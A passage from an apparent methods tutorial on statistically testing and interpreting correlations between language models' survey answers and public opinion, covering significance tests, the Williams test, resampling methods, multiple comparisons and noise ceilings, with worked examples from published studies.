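Labelling answers as liberal or conservative also takes judgement. *Is the Supreme Court veering rightward?* defines the conservative position as the one with more support among Republicans than among Democrats. In comparisons between the two parties, this rule guarantees that Republican support for the conservative position is higher in every case. The rule is less circular in comparisons between a model and the public, because the model's answers don't affect the labels. But some labels rest on tiny differences. In *Van Buren v. United States*, a case about access to government databases, 31.8% of Republicans and 31.2% of Democrats agreed with the ruling, which is labelled conservative in Xu and colleagues' table. This 0.6-point gap is well within sampling error,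 so another sample could easily have reversed the label.

Researchers should write down the coding rule before they see the model's answers. Otherwise, they could try several codings and report the one with the most striking r, perhaps without meaning to mislead. They should then repeat the calculation with at least one other reasonable coding, with doubtful cases such as *Van Buren* reversed or left out, and with r_c. Carlier and colleagues similarly recommend using two very different measures and checking whether the conclusions agree. If r changes as much as it does in the eight cases, researchers should report every version and explain what each one measures.

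## Testing a correlation, and the difference between two

If Jessee and colleagues had asked the public about 32 other Supreme Court cases, every correlation that Xu and colleagues computed from their survey would have been somewhat different. Significance tests and confidence intervals estimate how much of a correlation could be due to such chance. Testing whether one correlation differs from zero is fairly simple, but finding out whether a model is closer to one entity than to another requires a different test and usually many more questions.

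### Is r different from zero?

The standard test converts r into

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

where n is the number of questions. Suppose the two entities' support shares follow normal distributions and have nothing to do with each other. Then t follows Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with slightly thicker tails than the normal curve. The p-value is the probability, under those assumptions, of a t at least this far from zero in either direction. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

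Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama over 32 cases, so t is 3.42 and p is about 0.002. With 32 questions, t must reach 2.042 for significance at the 5% level and 3.646 at the 0.1% level. Solving the formula for r gives the thresholds stated earlier, 0.349 and 0.554.

A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value because it shows which true correlations fit the data. The usual method uses Fisher's z, the conversion described earlier for averaging correlations. The standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3), or 0.186 for 32 questions. An r of 0.53 becomes a z of 0.590, and adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives limits of 0.226 and 0.954. Converting these limits back to r gives a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.74.

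| Comparison | r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-instruct and Dolma | 0.63 | 0.36 to 0.80 |
| OLMo-sft and Dolma | 0.57 | 0.28 to 0.77 |
| Llama 3 70B and RedPajama | 0.53 | 0.22 to 0.74 |
| Llama 3 70B and Democrats | 0.48 | 0.16 to 0.71 |

All four intervals are wide. Even the strongest result could reflect a modest relation or a very close one.

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a relation that exists. If the true correlation between a model and the public were 0.30, a test on 32 questions would find it significant only about 38% of the time. Reaching 80% power would require a true correlation of about 0.48, or about 85 questions if the correlation were still 0.30. Most models in the Supreme Court study had no significant correlation with survey respondents, but with this little power, these results are weak evidence that no relation exists.

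### What the p-value treats as random

The calculation treats the questions as a random sample from a larger pool, so n would still be 32 if YouGov had interviewed a million people. More respondents or model replies make the shares more accurate, which tends to raise r, but they don't add data points.

Jessee and colleagues chose 32 prominent cases, which are not a random sample from any real population. The p-value is still useful as the chance of getting an r this large if the two lists of shares were paired at random. Extending the result to other cases requires judging that they resemble these.

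A confidence interval for a correlation can be much too narrow if it leaves out a source of variation. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, tested this on the correlation between automatic quality scores and human ratings across programs that summarise articles. They split both the programs and the articles in half, computed a 95% interval from one half of the data, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. In one dataset, the interval contained that correlation 80% of the time when it allowed only for the choice of programs, 68% when it allowed only for the choice of articles, and 94% when it allowed for both.

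Survey comparisons have the same structure, with questions in one dimension and prompts, replies and respondents in the other. An interval based only on questions covers new questions put to the model in the same way, but it is too narrow for a claim about new questions in new wordings. Having few replies per question makes the problem worse. Homan, Korn and colleagues conclude in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) that for many common measures, even five to ten responses per item from each model and each team of human raters are too few for reliable tests.

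### Questions on the same topic

The t test also assumes that the questions are independent, but some of the Supreme Court cases clearly aren't. Two concern President Trump's tax records, and public support for those rulings was 60.9% and 61.3%. Two are about firing employees, one for being gay and one for being transgender, and another two come from a single dispute over Arizona's voting rules. An entity's answer to one case in each pair largely predicts its answer to the other.

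If each pair counted as one question, n would be 29 and the threshold for significance at the 0.1% level would rise from 0.554 to 0.579. OLMo-sft's correlation with Dolma, 0.57, would then not be significant at that level, assuming merging the pairs left r unchanged.

Broader topics can have a larger effect. Suppose a survey has m questions on each topic. Let ρₓ be the correlation between one entity's shares on questions from the same topic, and ρᵧ the same for the other entity. When the two entities are unrelated, the variance of r is larger than the t test assumes by a factor of about

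1 + (m − 1)ρₓρᵧ

If a survey has 32 questions, four on each of eight topics, and both correlations are 0.5, the factor is 1.75. The survey is then equivalent to about 18 independent questions, and r has to reach about 0.47 to be significant at the 5% level. If only one entity's answers cluster by topic, the product of the two correlations is zero and the ordinary test is fine.

### Skewed shares and single questions

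Xu and colleagues cite Kowalski (1972), *On the Effects of Non‐Normality*, for their p-values. Kowalski simulated non-normal data and tried to reconcile earlier studies that disagreed about how much non-normality matters. Blair and Lawson, in *Another Look at the Robustness of the Product-Moment Correlation Coefficient*, give a counterexample to his remark that "everyone seems to agree" that r behaves well when the true correlation is zero. They drew pairs of unrelated samples from a distribution in which 90% of the values sit close together and the rest trail off far to one side. The test produced far too many positive correlations and too few negative ones, and for most significance levels, 100 observations were not enough to fix this.

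In *A robust Pearson correlation test for a general point null*, Hutson (2019) tested Fisher's method on variables with occasional extreme values. The variables had a true correlation of zero but were not independent. The false positive rate of a one-sided test, which should have been 5%, rose from 12% with 10 observations to 19% with 200.

Support shares are probably safer than these examples because they can't go below 0% or above 100%, which rules out extreme values like those Hutson used. The t test is also exact for two unrelated lists if either one is normally distributed. Public support for the 32 rulings is spread fairly smoothly from 29% to 90%, so an unusual distribution of model answers has little effect on the test's accuracy in that comparison.

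The risk is greater when both lists are skewed. Suppose a model always backs 30 of the 32 rulings and never the other two. Its shares are slightly more skewed than Blair and Lawson's distribution, and its r with any entity depends only on how much less that entity supports those two rulings than the other 30.

One or two data points can decide the result even in larger samples. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, examined automatic scores for machine translation from a 2019 competition. One score, YiSi-2, had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings over 22 English-to-German systems, but −0.01 when two outlying systems were removed. For English to Russian, removing a single system changed YiSi-2's correlation from −0.77 to 0.13. Correlations were even less stable in small samples. In one set of German-to-English systems, the widely used BLEU score had a correlation of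 1 with human ratings over the systems ranked second to fifth, and −1 over the top four.

To find outliers, Mathur and colleagues measure each human score's distance from the median and divide it by 1.483 times the median of all such distances. They remove systems for which the result is above 2.5. They apply this rule only to the human scores, because a system that people and the automatic score rate very differently is evidence about the automatic score. By the same reasoning, researchers shouldn't drop a survey question just because the model's answer looks strange. A simple check is to recompute r with each question left out in turn and report the lowest and highest values.

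### A permutation test over questions

A permutation test replaces the assumption of normality with shuffling:

1. Compute r from the real data.
2. Keep one entity's shares in place and shuffle the other's among the questions.
3. Compute r again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 10,000.
5. Count the shuffles in which r is at least as far from zero as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. The result is the p-value.

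The invented town has only four proposals, so we can check all 24 orders of the model's shares instead of sampling them. Four of the 24 give an r at least as far from zero as the observed 0.90 (two positive and two negative), so p is 4/24, or 0.17, compared with 0.10 from the t test. Even the order with the highest r would have a p-value of 2/24, or 0.083, so no order of these figures could be significant at the 5% level.

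Shuffling breaks every connection between the two lists, including any that r doesn't measure. The test can therefore reject too often when the true correlation is zero but the lists are related in some other way. Hutson recommends a version by DiCiccio and Romano, which divides each r by an estimate of its standard error before comparing the results. On the data with extreme values, this version's false positive rate stayed between 3.9% and 4.4%, while Fisher's method reached 19%.

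For Cohen's r_c, which measures deviations from 50%, the researcher instead decides at random, for each question, whether to reverse one entity's answers, as in the earlier calculation of its chance value. This keeps the strength of each opinion and randomises only which side it favours.

### A bootstrap over questions

The bootstrap gives an interval without relying on Fisher's formula:

1. Draw 32 questions at random from the 32 in the survey, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
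2. Compute r over the drawn questions, keeping each question's two shares together.
3. Repeat 10,000 times.
4. Sort the results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the limits of the 95% interval.

Each draw contains about 20 different questions on average, and any given question is missing from about 36% of the draws. If r depends heavily on one question, a histogram of r across the draws may have two humps, one for draws with that question and one for draws without.

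A bootstrap interval from 32 questions is still approximate. The simulations in *Estimation of Correlation Confidence Intervals Via the Bootstrap* (DelosReyes and Padilla, 2021) gave acceptable results if one of the two variables was normal or if there were more than 200 observations.

If questions cluster by topic, researchers can resample whole topics instead of single questions, though the interval tends to be too narrow when there are only a few topics. They can also resample the prompts in each round to allow for differences in wording, and resample the replies and respondents to allow for sampling error in the shares. Resampling replies and respondents adds random error to shares that already contain some, so the resulting correlations will be slightly too low on average.

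### Many tests at once

Xu and colleagues compared eight models with nine entities (the public, Democrats, Republicans, the court and five corpora), which makes 72 correlations. If no model were related to any entity, 5% of the tests, or three to four of the 72, would still be significant on average. They don't mention correcting for this.

The Bonferroni correction, which Deutsch and colleagues used, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 72 tests, p must be below 0.0007, which requires an r of about 0.57 with 32 questions. OLMo-instruct's correlation of 0.63 with Dolma is well above this threshold, OLMo-sft's 0.57 is at it, and both of Llama 3 70B's correlations are below it.

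Applying the same threshold to all 72 results is too strict, because the tests overlap. Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR correlate highly with one another, so a model that resembles one of them by luck will probably resemble all three. Six models correlated significantly with all three corpora. Because of the overlap, these 18 significant results amount to far fewer than 18 separate pieces of evidence, but they are still many more than chance would normally produce.

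The results for people, by contrast, could be due to chance. Comparing eight models with four human groups takes 32 tests, so we would expect one or two significant results even if no model resembled any of the groups. Xu and colleagues discuss two, Llama 3 70B with Democrats and T0 with the public, and either could still be real.

One less strict correction is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/72. That result and all those before it count as significant. The procedure is meant to keep false positives to about 5% of the significant results, rather than to avoid them entirely.

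A permutation test can account for the overlap directly. The researcher shuffles the questions in the same way for all eight models, recomputes all 72 correlations and records the largest absolute value. After many shuffles, the 95th percentile of the recorded values is the threshold for the whole table. Because each shuffle preserves the similarities among the models and among the entities, the threshold is no stricter than necessary.

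*Evaluation of statistical approaches for association testing in noisy drug screening data* reports that formula-based tests can produce many more false positives than they should at the very small p-values that corrections require, even with several hundred observations, and recommends permutation tests as the default. With a threshold of 0.0007, a permutation test needs well over 1,400 shuffles to find anything significant.

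### Why comparing two p-values doesn't work

A model that correlates significantly with Democrats but not with Republicans is not necessarily closer to Democrats. *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?* (García‐Pérez, 2024) gives an example in which, with 120 observations, a correlation of 0.180 is significant and one of 0.179 is not, though the difference is negligible. *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment* (Graham and Baldwin, 2014) points out that checking whether the two confidence intervals overlap is also a poor guide, because each interval is calculated without accounting for the connection between the two correlations.

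The model's correlations with Democrats and Republicans are connected because both use the same model answers to the same questions. Suppose the model gives unusually high support to one ruling. If that ruling is popular with both groups, both correlations rise and the difference between them hardly changes. If it is popular only with Democrats, the correlation with Democrats rises and the correlation with Republicans falls. The uncertainty in the difference therefore depends on how similar the two groups are. If their shares correlate perfectly, the model's correlations with them must be identical.

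### The Williams test

The Williams test takes this third correlation into account. Call the model m and the two entities a and b. The test statistic is

t = (r_ma − r_mb) √[ (n − 1)(1 + r_ab) / ( 2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + r̄²(1 − r_ab)³ ) ]

where r̄ is the average of r_ma and r_mb, and

K = 1 − r_ma² − r_mb² − r_ab² + 2 r_ma r_mb r_ab

If the two true correlations are equal and the data are normal, t approximately follows Student's t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom.

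Llama 3 70B correlates at 0.53 with RedPajama and 0.48 with Democrats. If RedPajama and Democrats correlate at 0.3, K is 0.551. The two terms in the denominator are then 2 × 0.551 × 31/29, or 1.179, and 0.505² × 0.7³, or 0.087, which add up to 1.266. The numerator is 31 × 1.3, or 40.3. The square root of 40.3/1.266 is 5.64, and multiplying it by the difference of 0.05 gives a t of 0.28, well below the 2.045 needed for significance at the 5% level. If the correlation with RedPajama stayed at 0.53, the correlation with Democrats would have to fall to about 0.14, a gap of 0.39, for the difference to be significant.

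The assumed 0.3 affects how large a gap must be for the test to detect it, but a difference of 0.05 is not significant at any plausible value.

| Correlation between the two entities | t for 0.53 against 0.48 | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.14 |

The more alike two entities are, the smaller the difference the test can detect. For this reason, Graham and Baldwin warn against ranking entities by their number of significant wins. A model might be significantly closer to Dolma than to five other entities, but significantly closer to Democrats than to only two, simply because more entities on the list resemble Dolma.

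García‐Pérez compared ten tests for this problem, using 500,000 simulated datasets for each combination of settings. Five tests had false-positive rates far from 5% in some conditions. Of the other five, the Williams test was the most accurate, but all had practically the same power, so the choice among them matters little. Researchers should still say which test they used. García‐Pérez found 27 psychology papers from 2023 that had used one popular program to compare correlations of this kind, and ten of them did not name the test.

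The simulations also covered data that weren't normally distributed. Errors were smallest when the distribution was confined to a fixed range, as support shares are, and severe when it had long tails. Larger samples made the severe errors worse.

### A misprint in the Supreme Court paper

The Williams formula in Xu and colleagues differs from the one above in having 1 plus the model's correlation with one of the two entities where 1 + r_ab belongs. Graham and Baldwin, García‐Pérez, and the code of the Python library nlpstats all use r_ab there, the correlation between the two variables being compared.

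The mistake probably came from relabelling the variables. Graham and Baldwin number the shared variable 3, so the correlation between the other two is r₁₂. Xu and colleagues made variable 1 the shared one and changed the denominator to match, but left ρ₁₂ in the numerator. Their description of the test still treats variable 3 as the shared one.

An example in *r.test function*, the help page for a test in the R package psych, confirms the error. It gives a t of −0.89 for correlations of 0.4 and 0.5, a third correlation of 0.1 and 103 observations. The formula above gives the same value, but the formula in the Supreme Court paper gives −1.01.

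For Llama 3 70B, the misprint would change t only from 0.28 to 0.31. It could matter more for the OLMo models. OLMo-instruct's correlation with Dolma is 0.63, and Dolma and the public are almost uncorrelated. For the difference to be significant, the model's correlation with the public has to be below about 0.20 with the correct formula, but only below about 0.30 with the misprinted one. If Xu and colleagues ran the test with standard software, the misprint doesn't affect their results. Their released code should show whether they did.

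This formula has been misprinted before. The US Environmental Protection Agency's page *The Hotelling/Williams Test for the Difference Between Two Dependent Correlations* warns that John Van Sickle's 2003 article about the test printed the formula incorrectly, and refers readers to a 2005 correction.

### No significant difference is not equality

The Williams test found no significant difference between Llama 3 70B's correlations with RedPajama and with Democrats. This doesn't show that the model is equally close to both, because with 32 questions the test would miss most real differences. For example, if the true correlations were 0.53 and 0.23, and RedPajama and Democrats correlated with each other at 0.3, the test would detect the difference only about a third of the time.

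The free program *cocor* (Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) computes a confidence interval for the difference between two correlations, using a method from Guang Yong Zou. The method combines the Fisher intervals of the two correlations and adjusts for the dependence between them. For correlations of 0.53 and 0.48, again with a correlation of 0.3 between the entities, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.30 to 0.40, so Llama 3 70B could be much closer to RedPajama, much closer to Democrats, or equally close to both.

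To show that two correlations are practically equal, researchers should decide beforehand the largest difference they would consider unimportant, for example 0.1. If the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.1 and 0.1, they can claim equality within that margin at the 5% level. For correlations like these, meeting that standard would take at least 250 questions, even if the two measured values were identical. Showing that a measured difference of 0.05 is significant would take about 1,400 questions.

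### Resampling tests for the difference

The bootstrap extends easily to the difference between two correlations. In each round, the researcher draws the questions, computes the model's correlations with both entities on that same draw, and records the difference. *Comparison of Reachable Workspace Capacity to Real-World Arm Use Performance*, a medical study of stroke patients, combines the main methods. It used Williams tests for three differences, a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the three p-values, and bootstrap intervals from 10,000 draws of whole patients.

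A permutation test for the difference swaps the two entities:

1. Standardise each entity's shares by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation.
2. For each question, toss a coin, and if it lands heads, swap the two entities' standardised shares.
3. Compute the model's correlation with each of the new lists and record the difference.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the proportion of recorded differences at least as large, in either direction, as the real one.

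The test assumes that if the model is equally close to both entities, their standardised shares are interchangeable. This is a stronger assumption than equal correlations, and it fails if, for example, a corpus has two extreme shares and the public has none.

Deutsch and colleagues found that a permutation test was much better than the Williams test or a bootstrap test at detecting a difference between two correlations. They compared ROUGE-1, which scores a summary by the words it shares with one written by a person, with damaged versions that used only some of the summary's words. The full version should correlate better with human ratings, so a good test should detect the difference. In 1,000 trials for each level of damage, the Williams test almost never detected it across the 16 summarising programs, and the bootstrap test did no better.

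They attribute the Williams test's failure to the moderate size of the correlations, which were around 0.6. In machine translation data with correlations averaging 0.9, the test found 81 significant differences among 231 pairs. When they lowered the average correlation to 0.6, only three differences remained significant. The highest correlation Xu and colleagues discuss is 0.63, so their comparisons are in the range where the test is weak.

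The advantage of permutation may not fully carry over to surveys. Deutsch and colleagues swapped the scores of individual summaries, 100 per program. A survey comparison has only one share per question for each entity, so there are far fewer values to swap. With 32 questions, a permutation test is unlikely to detect differences as small as those in the summarising data.

### A test over prompt wordings

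All the tests above check whether a result would hold for other questions. A result may also depend on how the researcher worded the prompts. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, designed a permutation test for this. They had ten models answer as 100 imaginary shoppers and asked whether each would buy sneakers or boots, with 50 wordings for sneakers and 25 for boots.

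A common test computes each shopper's preference and checks whether the average differs from zero, treating the shoppers as independent. But they all saw the same wordings, and a wording that makes one shopper more likely to say yes tends to do the same to the others. To measure the effect, Helm and Priebe split the sneaker wordings into two groups and compared the groups with each other. With 50 shoppers, the sign test, which counts how many shoppers lean each way, found a significant preference between 50% and 70% of the time for most models, when it should have done so 5% of the time.

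Their own test treats wordings as the units. For each pair of wordings, it averages the difference between the two products over all shoppers, then averages these results. To see what chance would produce, it randomly flips the sign of each result and recalculates the overall average many times. In the sneaker comparison, the test's false-positive rate was between 0% and 8%.

In Helm and Priebe's tests, as with the shares themselves, adding wordings helped more than adding repeats. With 50 shoppers, Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model showed a significant preference between sneakers and boots in 49% of trials with 5 wordings and 20 repeats, and in all trials with 20 wordings and 5 repeats. Part of this gain arises because five wordings allow only 32 patterns of signs. The smallest exact p-value is therefore 2/32, or 0.063, and the estimated p-value can fall below 0.05 only through random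 error in sampling the patterns.

The test compares average answers, but researchers could adapt it to correlations. For each prompt template, they would subtract the model's correlation with RedPajama from its correlation with Democrats, then flip the signs of these differences at random. This treats the questions as fixed, so a significant result would mean only that the model is closer to one entity on these 32 cases under most reasonable wordings. Xu and colleagues used six prompts, which allow 64 sign patterns and a smallest p-value of 0.031, so the model would have to be closer to the same entity under all six prompts for the result to be significant.

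## How large a correlation should be, and what studies have found

A correlation of 0.6 between a model's answers and the public's can be statistically significant but still low, because the answers of many pairs of countries correlate more strongly. Researchers can judge the size of r by comparing it with the correlation between two groups of people, the correlation achieved by a simple predictor that uses no language model, the correlations of other models, and the highest value that the noise in the data allows.

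### Another group of people

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, measured how similar public opinion is across countries. They took questions with a clear "for" and "against" side from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, on topics such as work, religion and the environment, and calculated the share of each country's respondents in favour. Across questions, these shares were positively correlated for every pair of countries they studied, with most correlations between 0.7 and 0.95.

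They then compared six models from Google and OpenAI with the same survey shares. Chatbots tend to agree too readily when asked directly whether they support a policy, so the researchers prompted each model to imagine asking 10 random people about a topic and to write out the replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled each reply as for, against or neither. The prompts were in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese and named no country, to test whether the language alone would bring out local values.

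The highest correlations between a model and a population were about 0.4. These are Spearman correlations, while the ones between countries are Pearson correlations, but this difference is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Survey results from most of the other countries would predict Danish opinion better than these models did when writing in Danish.

The comparison is fair only if both correlations use the same questions, coding and version of r. In the eight Supreme Court cases examined earlier, the correlation between Republicans and Democrats was 0.00, 0.71 or −0.46, depending on the coding. Llama 3 70B's correlation of 0.48 with Democrats would therefore need to be compared with the correlation between the two parties over the same 32 cases, with answers coded as support for the ruling in both.

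The correlation also depends on which questions are asked. Ramezani and Xu report a correlation of 0.94 between European and North American ratings of moral topics. Their topics include theft and violence, which people condemn almost everywhere, and such items raise the correlation between any two populations.

### A predictor with no language model

If countries resemble one another this closely, the average of all the others is a good guess for any one of them. Suppose every pair of countries has a correlation of ρ, and their shares are equally spread out. The average of k other countries then correlates with the remaining one at

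ρ√k / √[1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With a ρ of 0.8 and 50 other countries, a model that had learned what people tend to think everywhere, but nothing specific to Denmark, could reach an r of about 0.89 with the Danes' answers.

When researchers correlate across countries on a single question, the average across countries can't be used as a predictor, because it is the same number for every country and r is undefined. Leaving each country out of its own average makes r exactly −1, because the average of the rest falls linearly as the score of the country left out rises. A simple predictor for this version of r has to vary between countries for some other reason, as the average of each country's neighbours does.

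A model's result can be more impressive when a simple predictor does poorly. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) studied 22 questions that were new in the 2026 round of a survey of Baltimore and its surrounding county. GPT-4.1 played each of the 1,271 people who had answered the 2025 round, using their demographic details and their earlier answers to 258 questions. The researchers registered its predictions before anyone had answered the new questions, so the model could not have memorised the results.

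Over the 22 questions, the Spearman correlation between the model's predicted average answers and the actual averages was 0.71. Two statistical predictors built from the 2025 answers alone had correlations of 0.22 and 0.19. With so few questions, the 95% interval for the model's correlation is wide, from 0.34 to 0.90, but its lower end is above the correlations of both statistical predictors.

### Other models

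Models can also resemble one another more than they resemble people. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave 28 models 680 moral dilemmas with two possible actions, neither clearly better. In one, the choice is whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. They collected ten replies to each of six versions of every question and estimated the probability that a model would choose the first action. They correlated these probabilities between models, leaving out models that were unsure or that changed their answers with the wording.

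GPT-4, two of Anthropic's Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 all correlated with one another at 0.75 or more. None of the four correlated above 0.28 with any model in a second group, which was mostly open-source. Because the researchers had removed the inconsistent models, noise probably doesn't explain the low figures. The study compares 2023 models only with one another, but it shows why between-model correlations are worth reporting. If several models correlate at 0.5 with the public and at 0.8 with one another, much of their similarity does not come from matching public opinion.

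### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model would not reach an r of 1 with a survey, because the survey's figures contain sampling error. Suppose each measured share is the true share plus random error. The reliability of a set of shares, R, is the fraction of their variance that comes from true differences between questions. If the people's shares have reliability Rₕ and the model's have reliability Rₘ, then

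measured r = true r × √(Rₕ × Rₘ)

The true r can't be above 1, so on average the measured r can't be above √(Rₕ × Rₘ), the noise ceiling. If the model's shares have no random error, Rₘ is 1 and the ceiling is √Rₕ. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of how authentic images look to people and to neural networks, uses both forms of the ceiling.

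To estimate Rₕ, a researcher can split the respondents at random into two halves, calculate every question's share in each half, and correlate the two lists. Each half has only half the people, so this correlation is lower than the reliability of the full sample. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for that:

Rₕ = 2r_half / (1 + r_half)

The researcher should repeat the split many times and average the results. The same method works for a model if the halves contain different prompts as well as different replies.

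Bafna and colleagues made 1,000 such splits. They tested whether GPT-4.1 could rank the new questions by average answer, by how much answers varied, and by how far apart two groups' answers were. The third column below gives the results of applying the two formulas to their split-half figures. These results are approximate because the formulas are for Pearson's r and the figures are Spearman correlations.

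| What the questions are ranked by | Two halves of the respondents | Ceiling for the full sample | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Variance of answers | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| City minus county | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Black minus White | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Full-time employed minus unemployed | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Conservative minus liberal | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

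In their main comparison, Bafna and colleagues use the split-half correlation as the ceiling, which is too low because half of a sample is a noisy predictor of the other half. By that standard, the model's 0.57 for employment is as good as it could be, but a perfect predictor would have a correlation of about 0.84 with the full sample. The split-half correlation is still a useful comparison because it shows how well a second survey of half the size would do.

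For a national poll, the ceiling depends mostly on the model. If true support varies across questions with a standard deviation of 15 points and the poll's sampling error is 1.4 points, Rₕ is 0.99. If the model's true shares have a standard deviation of 20 points and a sampling error of 9 points, Rₘ is 0.83. The ceiling is then 0.91, and polling more people would hardly raise it.

Dividing the measured r by the ceiling gives an estimate of the true r, a correction that Charles Spearman published in 1904. Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels over Symbols*, use a version of it to compare neural networks with people on memory tasks. They split the 20 people in half, do the same with each network's six training runs, and divide the correlation between network and people by the square root of the product of the two split-half correlations.

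*Measured or Real?* (2026) states that Spearman's correction assumes the errors average to zero for every item and the errors on one side are independent of those on the other. A model's preference for the option labelled A breaks the first assumption if the labels never change, and dividing by the ceiling does not remove the resulting error. The correction also fails when a reliability is close to zero, because dividing by a very small number can give a "true" correlation above 1. This happened in 70 of 100 image categories in one of the paper's tests. Researchers should also report the uncorrected r, and should not apply the correction unless they can show that both reliabilities are well above zero.

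Noise also complicates the results of Rystrøm and colleagues. They measured each model's consistency by correlating its answer shares from repeated prompts, and found that consistency predicted a model's similarity to people better than its skill in the language did. Some of that relation is a statistical effect of noise, since a less reliable model has a lower maximum correlation with people whatever its values are. Resampled human answers correlated with each other at 0.66 to 0.84, and the models were less consistent than that. The resamples were presumably much smaller than the full surveys, because two countries could hardly have correlated at 0.95 if the surveys themselves had reliabilities no higher than 0.84.

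### Moral norms across countries

Ramezani and Xu found a correlation of 0.41 between GPT-3's scores and the World Values Survey across 1,028 points, one for each pair of a country and a moral topic. The data covered 55 countries and 19 topics, such as divorce and tax fraud. On a smaller Pew Research Center survey, with 40 countries and eight topics, the correlation was 0.50. It rose to 0.66 when GPT-3 answered multiple-choice questions instead.

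These are pooled correlations, so they mix differences between topics with differences between countries. A model that rates theft as less acceptable than divorce everywhere will get a positive r even if it gives every country the same ratings. In another experiment, Ramezani and Xu trained GPT-2 further on the survey answers, and the results suggest that topics matter more than countries. r rose from 0.23 to 0.76 for countries left out of this training, but only from 0.29 to 0.51 for topics left out. After training on every topic, the model's predictions carried over to new countries with little loss, as the average of all other countries' answers would.

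They also tested whether models' scores vary most on the topics countries disagree about most. For each topic, they calculated the standard deviation of the countries' ratings and of the model's scores, then correlated the two across topics. The correlation for GPT-2 Medium was 0.73 on the World Values Survey. GPT-3's correlation was not significant, and its scores varied more for theft than for abortion, as if theft were the more controversial topic.

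Two later studies from Utrecht University gave very different results for the same models. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou et al., 2025) correlated ratings over country-topic pairs. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer et al., 2025) correlated the variance of each topic across countries.

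| Model and survey | What was correlated | Ramezani and Xu | Utrecht studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, World Values Survey | Ratings | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| GPT-2 Large, Pew | Ratings | 0.47 | −0.26 |
| GPT-2 Medium, World Values Survey | Spread across countries | 0.73 | −0.20 |

All three studies used log-probability scores and the same five pairs of moral terms, such as "right" and "wrong", but the wording around those terms differed. Ramezani and Xu used sentences beginning "In [country]", after finding that "People in [country] believe" gave substantially worse results. The Utrecht studies used both wordings.

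The Utrecht researchers also replaced missing and "don't know" answers with 0 before averaging, on a scale where 1 means "never justifiable". They did this to keep such answers from distorting the averages, but the zeros distort them further, because each one counts as a harsher judgement than "never justifiable". Either choice could have lowered the correlations, whatever GPT-2 had learned. For the comparison of spread, chance is another possible cause. To be significant, r has to reach about 0.46 with 19 topics and 0.71 with Pew's eight, so one model's 0.62 on the Pew topics was not significant.

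Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues tested about 20 models. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.50 with the World Values Survey and 0.62 with Pew, and the much smaller Gemma 9B was close behind at 0.44 and 0.57. Llama 2 70B had correlations of −0.33 and −0.60. The researchers had no access to token probabilities for OpenAI's models, so they asked those models for a number between −1 and 1, and they warn against comparing the resulting scores directly with the others.

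Llama 2's negative correlations are also suspect. A model with no knowledge of moral norms should have an r near zero. An r of −0.60 over hundreds of pairs means the model's scores tended strongly to fall as the survey's rose. This suggests a fault in the prompts or scoring more than a model that approves of what people condemn.

### Country averages and individual people

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, shows how much r can depend on what the researcher correlates, even for the same model and answers. "Silicon sampling" means having a language model play survey respondents. Wang used the 2026 release of the European Social Survey's eleventh round, with 30 countries and 42 questions on subjects such as trust in the police, immigration, health and happiness.

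Wang sampled 685 respondents from each country and turned 20 facts about each one into a short description, such as "I live in Germany. I am female. I am 52 years old." Two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, then took on the role of each respondent and answered every question with a single number. The main results come from Qwen.

| Version of r | What each point is | Points per correlation | Result for Qwen |
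|---|---|---|---|
| Across country means | A country's average on one question | 30 | Median 0.44 over 42 questions |
| Within a country | One person's answer to one question | Up to 685 | Median 0.03 over 1,260 country-question cells |
| Country profile | A question's average in one country | 42 | 0.69 (Bulgaria) to 0.91 (Finland) |
| Pooled | A country's average on a question | 1,260 | 0.82 |

All four rows describe the same answers. The correlation across country means measures how well the model predicts differences between countries, such as Finns trusting their police more than Bulgarians do, while the correlation within a country measures how well it predicts which Finns trust the police. Wang reports the pooled correlation only as a "labeled counterexample", to show how misleading it can be.

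The pooled correlation is high largely because the questions use different scales. Answers run from 0 to 10 on 23 of the 42 questions, and from 1 to 4 or 1 to 5 on most of the others. Pooling them inflates r, much as pooling shares from questions with different numbers of options does. An invented example with three countries shows the effect on averages.

| Question | People's averages | Model's averages | r |
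|---|---|---|---|
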